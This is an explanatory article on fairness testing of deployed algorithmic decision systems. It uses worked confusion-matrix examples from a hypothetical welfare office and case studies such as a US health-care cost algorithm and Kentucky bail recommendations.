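# Algorithmic bias in deployed AI systems: fairness testing in the deployment, stabilisation and maturity phases

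## What is tested, and the three phases of a system in use

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference, not justified by a system's legitimate purpose, in how the system treats or affects different groups of people. It can occur in software that employers use to rank job applicants, lenders use to assess borrowers and public authorities use to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Fairness testing measures such differences, mostly between protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law or the organisation forbids unjustified unequal treatment. An organisation can do part of this testing on stored data before release. After release, the system is applied to people whom the stored data may represent badly, and staff begin to act on its outputs, so a good result before release does not show how the system will treat people a year later.

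The word "bias" alone has a wider meaning. The ISO/IEC technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) uses it for any systematic difference in the treatment of objects, people or groups. Every system that sorts cases is biased in this sense, because sorting means treating cases differently. Its example is a university that mostly hires people with relevant qualifications. This policy is biased but can still be fair, as long as the university does not define "relevant" in a way that discriminates.

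Algorithmic bias is an unjustified difference in how a system treats groups of people. *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, similarly warns of systems that treat certain groups less favourably "without objective justification". Whether a difference is justified depends on the use. Profiling by age may be unacceptable in recruitment, as ISO/IEC notes, while age can be critical in evaluating a medical treatment.

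### A welfare office and its confusion matrix

Suppose a welfare office receives more applications than its staff can examine closely. The office buys a model, a program trained on past applications and the results of past checks. For each new application, the model calculates a score, here the estimated probability that the application contains an error large enough to change the payment. The office sets a threshold of 50%, and the system flags every application that scores at or above it. A caseworker reviews the flagged applications and decides whether to pay, correct or refuse them. The office pays the other applications without review. Amsterdam piloted a system of this kind.

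To find out how well the flags work, the office has specialists check 100 applications in full, whatever their scores. A confusion matrix sorts the applications by whether the system flagged them and what the specialists found.

| | Application contains an error | Application is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 76 |
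| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

"Positive" means only that the system raised a flag, which is bad news for the applicant. The system was right in 88 cases, counting both true positives and true negatives, so its accuracy is 88%. By comparison, a system that never flagged anyone would be 80% accurate, because 80 of the applications are correct.

The false positive rate is also easy to confuse with the false positive share. Both measure wrongly flagged applications, the rate as a percentage of correct applications (8 of 80, or 10%) and the share as a percentage of all applications (8 of 100, or 8%).

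The office chooses the threshold. If it raises the threshold to 70%, the system might flag 14 applications, of which 11 contain an error and 3 do not. Accuracy stays at 88%, but the system now misses 9 errors instead of 4 and sends 3 applicants with correct papers to a needless check instead of 8. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false positive subjects an honest applicant to delay and questions about their private life, while a false negative leaves a wrong payment in place. In its annex on fairness across the AI lifecycle, ICO (2023) makes the same point about lending, noting that a loan to someone who defaults can cost more than a good loan earns, which affects where the lender should set its decision boundary.

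Testing covers the caseworker as well as the system. Reviewers may trust flags too readily (automation bias) or apply their own prejudices. A caseworker might clear one group's flagged applications after a phone call but demand documents from another group, making the final decisions biased even if the flags are not. The ICO therefore tells organisations to monitor the combined accuracy of the system and reviewer, and to record overrides, cases where the reviewer departs from the system's recommendation.

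### Statistical bias and plain inaccuracy

Statistical bias is a consistent numerical offset between an estimate and the true value. If the welfare model sets every score ten percentage points too high, it has statistical bias, even though the error is the same for everyone. If it overstates only women's scores by that amount, it also treats women and men differently, because women with a true risk of 40% reach the 50% threshold and men with the same risk do not. Even a uniform offset can harm women more than men if more women have a true risk between 40% and 50%, because it pushes more of them over the threshold. A tester who finds an offset should check whom it moves across the threshold before dismissing it as harmless.

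Here "statistical bias" means only a numerical offset. In British guidance, the ICO uses the term more broadly, to cover unrepresentative samples, features or labels that are less accurate for some groups, and single models that ignore differences between groups. These are causes of algorithmic bias and are discussed later.

A very inaccurate system can spread its errors evenly across groups. The more common problem is an accurate system whose errors fall disproportionately on a small group. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), which sets requirements for Australian federal agencies, describes a cancer-detecting device with 90% average accuracy that could perform poorly for a minority. If the majority made up nine in ten patients, such a device could be right for 94% of the majority but only 54% of the minority. Overall accuracy does not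 show this gap, so testers have to calculate the confusion matrix separately for each group.

### Fairness testing and objective-conformance testing

Objective-conformance testing checks whether a system in use achieves the purpose for which its owner approved it, within the limits the owner set. Suppose the welfare office approved its system on three conditions: it flags no more than 25 in 100 applications, at least half the flags identify a real error, and it finds at least three quarters of all errors. The matrix above shows that the system meets all three, with 24 flags, 16 of them justified, and 16 of the 20 errors found.

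Of the same 100 applications, 50 are from women and 50 are from men. In each group, ten applications have an error and forty do not, so the base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is 20% in both. The table compares this system's results with the average results of a lottery that flags ten women and ten men at random.

| | Errors found, women | Errors found, men | Correct applications flagged, women | Correct applications flagged, men |
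|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office's system | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lottery | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The office's system passes the conformance test and fails the fairness test. A woman with a correct application is seven times as likely as a man to face a check, and the additional checks on women find no additional errors, which makes the difference hard to justify. (In a sample of 100 the gap could still be partly chance; assume that it persists over thousands of cases.)

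The lottery, by contrast, treats women and men alike on every figure in the matrix, but it finds 4 errors out of 20 and sends 16 people with correct papers to a check. ISO/IEC gives a more extreme example, a policy that rejects all candidates. This policy is unbiased in the sense that it treats everyone the same, but qualified candidates are unlikely to consider it fair.

An owner can make fairness one of the system's objectives by writing a limit on group differences into the approval, but fairness is still measured separately from task performance. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for the British public sector, lists fairness and "functional suitability", the degree to which a system fulfils its specified tasks, as two quality attributes, each with its own tests. The ICO's guidance on British data protection law, *How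 do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023), also requires AI systems that organisations use to infer things about people to be sufficiently accurate and to avoid discrimination.

Conformance includes verification, which confirms that a system meets its written requirements, and validation, which confirms that it is fit for its intended use in real conditions. Boban and the Digital Transformation Agency both distinguish the two. The welfare system could satisfy all three written conditions even if most of the errors it finds change a payment by only a few cents. It would then pass verification but fail validation, and the office might notice only after caseworkers had spent months working through the flags.

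### What testers can observe in each phase

The full matrix above exists only because specialists checked all 100 applications. In daily operation caseworkers check the flagged applications, which form the top row, so the office learns nothing about errors in the bottom row unless it also checks a sample there. Other fields have the same gap in their data. The ICO points out that a lender never observes what rejected applicants would have done with a loan, and nobody counts the fraud that investigators fail to detect. Testers can therefore learn about a system in use only from the outcomes that have come in, and the three phases of its life are based on which outcomes those are.

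The deployment phase consists of the final tests before release and the release itself. It includes shadow runs, in which the system processes real cases while its outputs affect nobody. Testers can calculate complete confusion matrices on past cases with known outcomes, and they can see whom the system would flag among today's applicants. They have no outcomes from live use, and they cannot yet see how caseworkers will respond once flags affect applicants.

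The stabilisation phase covers the first months of live use, when the office corrects its settings and establishes a baseline from real cases. The office can see flags, overrides and complaints immediately, but outcomes are few and arrive late. If it receives 1,000 applications a month, flags 240 of them and takes two months to complete each check, it has 240 outcomes at the end of the third month. If 5% of applicants belong to an ethnic minority and the system flags them at the average rate, about 12 of those outcomes are for minority applicants, far too few for a reliable comparison.

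The maturity phase is the long period of routine operation until the system is retired. Sample size is no longer the main obstacle, because after three years the same office has more than 8,000 outcomes, about 400 of them from the minority. It can compare each quarter with the baseline and look for fairness drift, a change over time in the gap between groups. But the applicants, the benefit rules and the software may all have changed by then, so a difference between two years can have several causes.

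Evidence is a better marker of the boundary between stabilisation and maturity than a date. A busy lender may have its baseline within weeks, whereas an employer that wants to know whether its recruits perform well may wait more than a year. A system can also return to an earlier phase, because a new model needs release tests however long its predecessor ran. Systems that keep learning during operation fit these phases least well, because their behaviour changes without a new version number and so without a new round of formal tests. The Digital Transformation Agency therefore calls for more rigorous monitoring of them.

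### Counterparts in official lifecycles

The three phases are a working division, and official documents divide the same years differently. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI system lifecycle* groups its stages under discover, operate and retire, and places integrate, deploy and monitor under "operate". Integration means installing and testing the system in an agency's own environment, deployment means moving it to where it processes live data, and monitoring covers operation and maintenance.

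The ICO divides the AI lifecycle into eight stages, which it calls indicative because the lifecycle has no standard format. One stage, "model deployment and monitoring", covers everything from release to retirement.

| Phase | Outcomes from live use | Stages of the Digital Transformation Agency | Stages of the ICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | None | Evaluate (formal tests), integrate, deploy | Model evaluation; start of deployment and monitoring |
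| Stabilisation | Few and late | Deploy (phased roll-out), early part of monitor | Deployment and monitoring |
| Maturity | Long series | Monitor, until decommissioning | Deployment and monitoring, until retirement |

Neither lifecycle has a separate stage for stabilisation. The Australian standard comes closest. Under its guidance on managing bias, agencies should configure, calibrate and monitor bias-related metrics during phased roll-out, then keep monitoring them during operations. These recommendations are in explanatory notes, which do not bind agencies, but phased roll-out itself and periodic testing after deployment are mandatory.

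The British material may change soon. The ICO is reviewing its fairness guidance following the Data (Use and Access) Act and preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

### Where research has concentrated

Most research on software fairness deals with the time before release. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) sorted 95 studies by the development stage they address. It placed 46 under implementation and 38 under testing, but only 7 under deployment and 9 under maintenance. Five studies appear under both deployment and maintenance, so 11 separate studies address systems at or after release.

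The same work also sorts the 95 studies by the lifecycle of machine learning. The largest group, with 34 studies, is "monitoring and model retraining", but much of this "monitoring" probably examines finished models, with no live system involved. Of those 34 studies, 30 also appear under testing in the software count, and only 11 under deployment or maintenance. The data sets also support this reading, since 48 studies used one fixed extract of American census data and 37 used a set of German credit records.

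For their mapping, Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched only Scopus, looking for computer science publications containing both "software" and "fairness", so they will have missed work on live systems in medical or statistical journals. The shortage they found has a parallel in the tools. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a 2017 checklist of 28 tests for production systems includes a check for inclusion before release, but none of its seven monitoring tests concerns fairness. Two open-source toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, assess a model at a single point in time. Some companies sell continuous checks. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, for example, recalculates bias metrics on live data at scheduled intervals.

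## Turning principles and objectives into requirements that can be tested

The welfare office in the example above might promise to treat all applicants equally, but a tester cannot check that promise as it stands. "Equally" could refer to the chance of being flagged, of being checked needlessly or of having an error go unnoticed, and nobody has said how much difference is acceptable.

*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) criticises a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". The requirement names no measure, such as approval rates or false positives. "Financial background" could mean income, employment history or place of residence, each of which can be a proxy for a protected characteristic, meaning that it indirectly reveals who belongs to a group. The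 paper argues that a requirement should state whom it protects, which characteristics must not be grounds for treating people differently, which attributes the system may use even if groups differ on them, and which notion of fairness applies. Eyesight is one such permitted attribute, since a licensing authority may refuse blind applicants a driving test.

### The parts of a requirement

Those four points define what a tester should measure. A usable requirement also needs a limit, a person responsible for the result and a consequence. The table applies the full template to the welfare office, using illustrative numbers.

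| Part | Question | The welfare office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What goes wrong for a person? | A needless check, with delay and private questions |
| People exposed | Who can suffer it? | Applicants with correct applications, and their families |
| Quantity | Which number tracks the harm? | The false positive rate |
| Comparison | Between whom, and over what period? | Women and men, every quarter |
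| Tolerance | How much is acceptable? | A gap of 3 percentage points, and a rate of 10% for either group |
| Person responsible | Who answers for the result? | The head of benefit operations |
| Action | What happens above the limit? | The office stops using the flags |

The harm comes first because it determines which quantity to measure. If the office worried more about underpaid applicants whose errors go unnoticed, it would need the false negative rate instead. People who never applied may also be exposed. The ICO points out that a system that manages childcare benefits also affects the claimants' children.

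The owner should be able to justify the tolerance by the number of people it affects. If 1,200 women submit correct applications in a quarter, a gap of three percentage points means 36 more needless checks than they would face at the men's rate. The 10% ceiling stops the office from closing the gap by flagging more men without cause.

The office should also decide in advance which differences could justify a gap. Perhaps self-employed people make more mistakes, and more men than women are self-employed. If the office waits for the results before deciding whether employment status counts as an excuse, somebody will be able to explain away almost any gap. The complete requirement might read:

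> Each quarter, the share of correct applications that the system flags must not differ between women and men by more than 3 percentage points, and must not exceed 10% for either group. Differences in employment status or household size do not justify a larger gap. The analysis team estimates both shares from the checks on flagged applications and from full checks on a random 10% of unflagged applications, and reports them within three months of the quarter's end. The head of benefit operations is responsible for the result. If the figures exceed either limit, the head stops using the flags within ten working days and selects applications for checking at random until a corrected version has passed the release tests.

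The random tenth supplies outcomes for unflagged applications. The calculation below assumes a quarter with 1,500 applications from women and 1,500 from men, and the error pattern from the earlier example.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Correct applications flagged | 210 | 30 |
| Unflagged applications in the sample | 105 | 123 |
| Correct applications among these | 99 | 117 |
| Estimated correct applications unflagged (times ten) | 990 | 1,170 |
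| False positive rate | 210 of 1,200 = 17.5% | 30 of 1,200 = 2.5% |

The gap is 15 points, five times the limit and too large to be chance. The rate for women also breaks the ceiling.

The measurement sample requires 228 full checks a quarter on people whom nobody suspects. These checks do the same harm that the requirement is meant to limit, so the office might check people's papers without contacting them where it can. The remedy, replacing the flags with random selection, finds far fewer errors, as the lottery did in the earlier example. An owner who has not accepted that loss in advance will be tempted to raise the tolerance after the first bad result.

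### Whether the target stands for the purpose

This requirement assumes that the system predicts the right thing, so objective-conformance testing has to examine that assumption too. A model's target, or label, is the recorded quantity that developers train it to predict. Often the organisation is interested in something that no record contains. In the ICO's example, an employer wants good employees but has only performance reviews and sales figures. Such a substitute is also called a proxy, in this case for the quantity of interest. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list the mismatch between the target and the quantity of interest as a recurring shortcoming of systems that use predictions to make decisions about people.

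*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turns the comparison into a procedure for organisations that already use algorithms. The tester finds the actual target, writes down the ideal target and looks for differences. Finding the actual target can take some persistence. In the worked example, a health organisation's staff describe their tool as a "risk engine", and when the tester asks which variable it predicts, the team lead says "risk". The tester finally learns from the developer's promotional material that the tool predicts a patient's total medical costs over the next year. The tester then asks which decision the tool supports. The tool is used to select patients for a programme of extra help, so the ideal target is a need for care that extra help can meet.

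The welfare office would also find a mismatch. Its model predicts errors that past caseworkers recorded, but its staff believe it predicts errors in applications. The records leave out errors the caseworkers overlooked and applications they never opened.

A system can fail a group even with the right target. Pulse oximeters estimate the right quantity, blood oxygen, from light passing through the skin, but they perform worse for Black patients. Comparing accuracy across groups can reveal this kind of failure. However, in their work with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues found wrong targets far more often. They know of no basic check that detects a wrong target, so someone has to specify what the system should predict.

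### The US health-care algorithm

The best-documented case of a wrong target comes from American programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm in live use at a large academic hospital.

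The researchers had data that outsiders seldom get: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, its target and the patients' later health records. The main sample, from 2013 to 2015, covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

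The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year. This seemed reasonable, since sick people generate costs and the programme was partly meant to save money.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. This happened because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poverty can still keep people from care through problems with transport, work or childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to doctors' behaviour and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system. An algorithm that predicts costs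 accurately therefore tends to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient.

The researchers ran a simulation to express this gap in programme places. They swapped White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Black patients' share of the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes that rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation did not use a new target. It swapped patients in one direction only and relied on their recorded conditions, which a working algorithm would have to predict. The 46.5% figure shows how large the gap was, but a better algorithm would probably select a smaller share.

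A separate experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new models, identical except for the target, on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
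| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the prediction target nearly doubled the Black share, while the models differed much less in how well they predicted. The health model captured more illness and less spending, which is a good trade-off if the programme's purpose is to treat illness.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

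### How the flaw escaped ordinary tests

An ordinary accuracy test compares predictions with the recorded target, and the algorithm did well on this test for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were well calibrated for cost across race, meaning that the same score implied roughly the same costs in both groups. The Society of Actuaries had also measured accuracy by cost when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one.

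A comparison of selection rates would have misled a tester even more. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the top group, so the algorithm appeared to favour them. Their share was too low given how sick they were, but a tester would have seen this only by comparing patients' health as well.

A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes the persistence of such errors to developers commonly treating accuracy as the match between predictions and labels. A test built on that idea cannot detect errors in the labels themselves. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, similarly distinguish between what a model has learned, what its data contain and what the real-world system requires. Testing what the model has learned against its data shows little about whether it meets those requirements.

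### Checking a target

One check compares the target with another measure of the same purpose from a different source. Obermeyer and colleagues used laboratory results and vital signs as well as diagnoses, and found that at equal scores Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients. Diagnoses alone share some of the weakness of costs, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer of them. For the welfare office, an independent measure would be the size of the error specialists find in each payment. If high scores mostly go with errors of a few cents, the target is a poor one.

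Even a target that fits the purpose on average may be less complete for one group than for another. To check, the tester compares the target between groups that are equal on what the system is meant to measure. This kind of comparison revealed the $1,801 difference. The welfare office could have specialists re-examine old files without seeing the earlier result. Suppose they find 40 real errors in the women's files and 40 in the men's, but caseworkers had recorded only 32 of the women's and 20 of the men's. A model trained on those records will underestimate men's errors, and a test against the same records will make its estimates look correct. According to the ICO, arrest records pose this problem in predictive policing because they may reflect racial bias in whom the police arrest.

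The tester should also compare the system with the process it replaces. At the hospital, doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, while random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

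But the doctors had been prompted by the scores, so their decisions do not show whom they would have chosen without the algorithm. A shadow run gives a cleaner comparison. Caseworkers select applications in their usual way, the system scores the same applications without showing them the scores, and specialists check both selections. If caseworkers already subjected women to too many needless checks, though, matching their record does not make the system fair.

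### How organisations set fairness requirements

Few practitioners seem to write requirements in a form like this. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 people with experience of AI projects in 23 countries. Only three described turning fairness concerns into quantified, documented requirements, and ten said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements. Three used explicit fairness metrics, while eleven used ordinary performance metrics as a proxy for fairness. One interviewee considered a model fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%, a threshold that the welfare system would meet with its accuracy of 88%.

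Sixteen of the 26 interviewees left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines against each other. A data science manager said that fairness lost priority unless somebody had explicitly made it a product requirement, which is a good practical reason to write it down. However, a written requirement can still be inadequate. Another interviewee's fairness requirement was that a model should predict traffic levels consistently across all road types. A tester could check something close to that, but it doesn't specify a harm or a group of people.

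These counts can't be generalised to the whole industry because Boufaied and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and several interviewees worked in fields such as remote sensing, where protected groups may seldom come up.

Published advice has a similar gap, with much more on repairing a model than on deciding what it has to satisfy. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) analysed 65 non-academic documents, including blog posts, reports and technical articles. In the passages that defined fairness, non-discrimination appeared 18 times and statistical criteria 8 times. Among the passages on managing fairness, 55 covered training models and reducing bias, 31 covered monitoring, 14 covered requirements and policy, and 9 covered testing.

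*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) offers a plausible reason: legal, ethical and technical specialists each hold part of the necessary knowledge, and practitioners often disagree about which notion of fairness applies. Someone needs the authority to settle these disagreements. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues recommend a steward from senior management who keeps a list of all the organisation's algorithms and works with a committee that includes outsiders. If nobody can fix a biased algorithm, they advise suspending or abandoning it.

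### When the objective itself is unequal

A written requirement commits the tester to an objective that somebody else chose. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit starting after this choice "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". In what they call bias laundering, an institution turns a political choice into a technical target, auditors test the system against that target, and the choice reaches the public with the authority of an audit. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision.

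Testing requires a fixed standard. Maghool and Ceravolo argue that bias has meaning only relative to defined goals or references. If testers could revise the objective during testing, two of them might reach opposite verdicts on the same figures, and a system owner who disliked the result could dismiss it as the tester's politics.

Ragnedda and Ruiu open with the health-care algorithm, but that case supports the reply as much as the objection. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the algorithm against a fixed standard, the programme's stated goal of finding patients with complex health needs, and the cost target failed. An auditor who had accepted "predict costs accurately" as the objective would have passed the algorithm. The objection is therefore much weaker if the owner bases the requirement on the programme's purpose and leaves the proxy open to challenge.

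The objection still holds when the problem is the system's purpose. Suppose the welfare office looks only for overpayments. Its system could treat women and men identically and meet every written condition, while applicants who receive too little never get a correction. Comparing women with men would not reveal this, because the policy disadvantages both. The ICO makes a related point about a private company that scans faces in a public space without safeguards. Equal accuracy across groups does not make the scanning fair, and the company also has to ask whether it should process the data at all.

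A tester has no authority to settle such questions but can make them harder to avoid. Before approval, the owner should record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without the system, and should consult the people affected while the decision can still change. The tester then applies the fixed requirement and reports any doubts about the objective separately, to someone with the power to reopen it. The welfare office would also have to explain, in the file that contains its 3-point limit, why it looks only for overpayments.

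## Finding where bias enters a system in use

When the welfare office's false positive rates break its limit, the office can measure the gap from those rates, but it still has to find the cause, because different causes need different repairs. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two engineers. One finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles, so she collects more images of women. The detector improves because its training data had included too few women. Her colleague collects more records of women for a model that seldom rates female job candidates as suitable, but its results don't change. That model had learned from biased human ratings, and the new records contained more of the same ratings.

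### What a system inherits from development

Suresh and Guttag distinguish six sources of harm, four of which arise while developers collect data and build the model. For each of these four, the table adds the trace it leaves and a test for it.

| Source | Mechanism | Trace in the data | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data accurately record an unequal world | Predictions are equally accurate for all groups and reproduce the inequality | Compare the results with the owner's objective; no statistic settles it |
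| Representation bias | A group supplies too few training examples | More errors for that group | Add examples from the group; its errors fall |
| Measurement bias | Records capture the same thing differently in different groups | Good results against the records, poor results against an independent measure | Re-examine a sample of cases without seeing the recorded result |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups in which the same feature means different things | At the same feature value, scores are too high for one group and too low for another | Fit a model for each group; errors fall without new data |

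Measurement bias includes the label problems described in the previous section, such as caseworkers' incomplete records and the health-care algorithm's use of costs. Unequal supervision also causes it, because a factory that watches one group of workers more closely will record more mistakes in that group. Suresh and Guttag illustrate aggregation bias with HbA1c, a blood marker for diabetes whose levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes.

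Their fifth source, evaluation bias, lies in the test itself. In two common collections of face images, only 7.4% and 4.4% of the pictures showed dark-skinned women, so commercial products that performed badly on these women could still score well overall. Biased labels in the test data can be even more misleading. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) examines software that outlines objects in pictures. On one set of face images, corrupting the labels more heavily reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

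Suresh and Guttag call the sixth source deployment bias, a mismatch between the problem a model was built to solve and the way people use it. Release tests can miss this mismatch and later changes in the population, so the causes of bias that arise in use need closer examination.

### A changed population

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of people a system assesses changes but the relation between their characteristics and the outcome stays the same. Suppose the welfare system wrongly flags 5% of correct applications from employees and 20% of those from self-employed people, regardless of sex. At release, a fifth of the correct applications from each sex come from self-employed people, so the false positive rate is 8% for both women and men. A new rule then opens the benefit to more self-employed women, and their share of women's correct applications rises to 60%. The false positive rate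 for women rises to 14%, while the rate for men stays at 8%.

This cause changes the input records but leaves error rates stable within each occupational group. To test for it, the analyst recalculates the women's rate using the old mix of occupations. Here the result is 8%, so the new mix explains the whole gap. If part of the gap remained, the analyst would have to look for a second cause. The office still cannot use the new mix to justify a larger gap, because its requirement ruled out employment status as a justification.

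Reweighting fails for people absent from the earlier data because there are no old error rates to reuse. Suresh and Guttag mention an image collection in which about 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it recognised categories such as "bridegroom" less well in pictures from Pakistan or India. This evidence comes from stored images, but the section on long-term operation covers measurements of live systems over several years.

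### Changed base rates

A group's base rate can also change, as when a new form leads more people in one group to make mistakes. The effect on the selection rate follows from a formula:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags. In this example, two groups each have a base rate of 30%, a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, so the system flags 31% of each group. The base rate of one group then rises to 50%, without any change to the model.

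| Per 100 members of the group | Base rate 30% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the outcome | 24 | 40 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 7 | 5 |
| Selection rate | 31% | 45% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 77% | 89% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |

The selection rates were equal and now differ by 14 percentage points. A monitor tracking only selection rates would flag this change, but one tracking only error rates would not.

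Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result that equalised odds still holds after such a shift, but equal selection rates and equal shares of correct flags may not. Equalised odds means that true positive and false positive rates are the same in every group. They also prove that a useful classifier cannot keep selection rates equal under two different sets of base rates unless the changes happen to cancel out. In the example, each 10-point rise in a group's base rate adds 7 points to its selection rate, so selection rates stay equal only if both base rates move by the same amount.

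The theorem assumes that, within each group, the recorded features of people with the outcome stay similar over time, as do those of people without it. Only the numbers of people with and without the outcome may change. If the new form causes a kind of mistake that was absent from the model's training data, the assumption fails and the true positive rate probably falls.

An analyst can rearrange the formula to estimate the new base rate before any outcomes arrive. A selection rate of 45% gives (45 − 10) / 70, or 50%. Asiaee and Aryan use more elaborate versions of this idea. But any selection rate between 10% and 80% gives a base rate between 0% and 100%, so the estimate cannot show whether the assumption holds. To test the assumption, the office needs outcomes from a random sample that includes unflagged cases. If both error rates match the baseline and the formula reproduces the new selection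 rate, the change in base rate is the likely cause.

The obvious repairs disrupt equalised odds. Because the odds of the outcome in the changed group rose from 30:70 to 50:50, the odds behind every score in that group should rise by the same factor, 7/3. A score of 30% should now be 50%, and a score of 50% should be 70%. If the office corrects the scores and leaves the threshold at 50%, it will flag everyone in the group whose old score was at least 30%. Both error rates in the table then change, and equalised odds, which survived the shift, no longer hold. Adjusting thresholds to restore equal selection rates has a similar effect. In one of Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, it increased the gap in equalised odds from 0.029 to about 0.15.

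Their experiments confirm the algebra. In synthetic data, the gap in equalised odds stayed near 0.03 as base rates diverged, while the gap in selection rates grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. However, the researchers constructed these shifts to satisfy the assumption, both in the synthetic data and when they resampled real data sets. They did not follow a live system, so how often real populations behave this way remains unknown. They also warn practitioners against using base rates to dismiss fairness concerns that have other causes.

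### A threshold set for other conditions

Thresholds usually reflect the conditions when someone chose them, such as the number of available caseworkers. When the office moves the threshold, a gap between groups can appear even though every score stays the same. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) gives a hypothetical example with two groups. At a threshold of 10, about 95% of each group gets a positive result, but at a threshold of 8, only 60% of one group does, compared with 90% of the other. The first threshold hid the fact that 35% of one group and only 5% of the other had scores between 8 and 10.

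A gap caused by a changed threshold appears on the day of the change, so it is easy to recognise if the office logs its settings. To check, the analyst applies the old threshold to the new scores. If the gap disappears, the change in threshold produced it. A threshold can also become outdated without anyone moving it. In the base-rate example, an uncorrected threshold of 50% flags members of the changed group only when their true risk is at least 70%.

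Ghosh and colleagues recommend comparing the groups' whole score distributions over time. This comparison doesn't require outcome data, so it can give an early warning. A real change in one group's base rate also makes the distributions diverge, so Ghosh and colleagues go too far in treating growing divergence as an indication of unfairness. Divergence is a good reason to collect outcomes before judging whether the system is unfair.

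### Staff who follow the system more for some groups

The best evidence of unequal overrides comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there were already receiving a risk level for each defendant. In June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that shortly before the law took effect, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

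*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used data on 142,089 cases to compare how bail decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk had received similar decisions.

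If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so an audit of the scores alone would have missed most of it.

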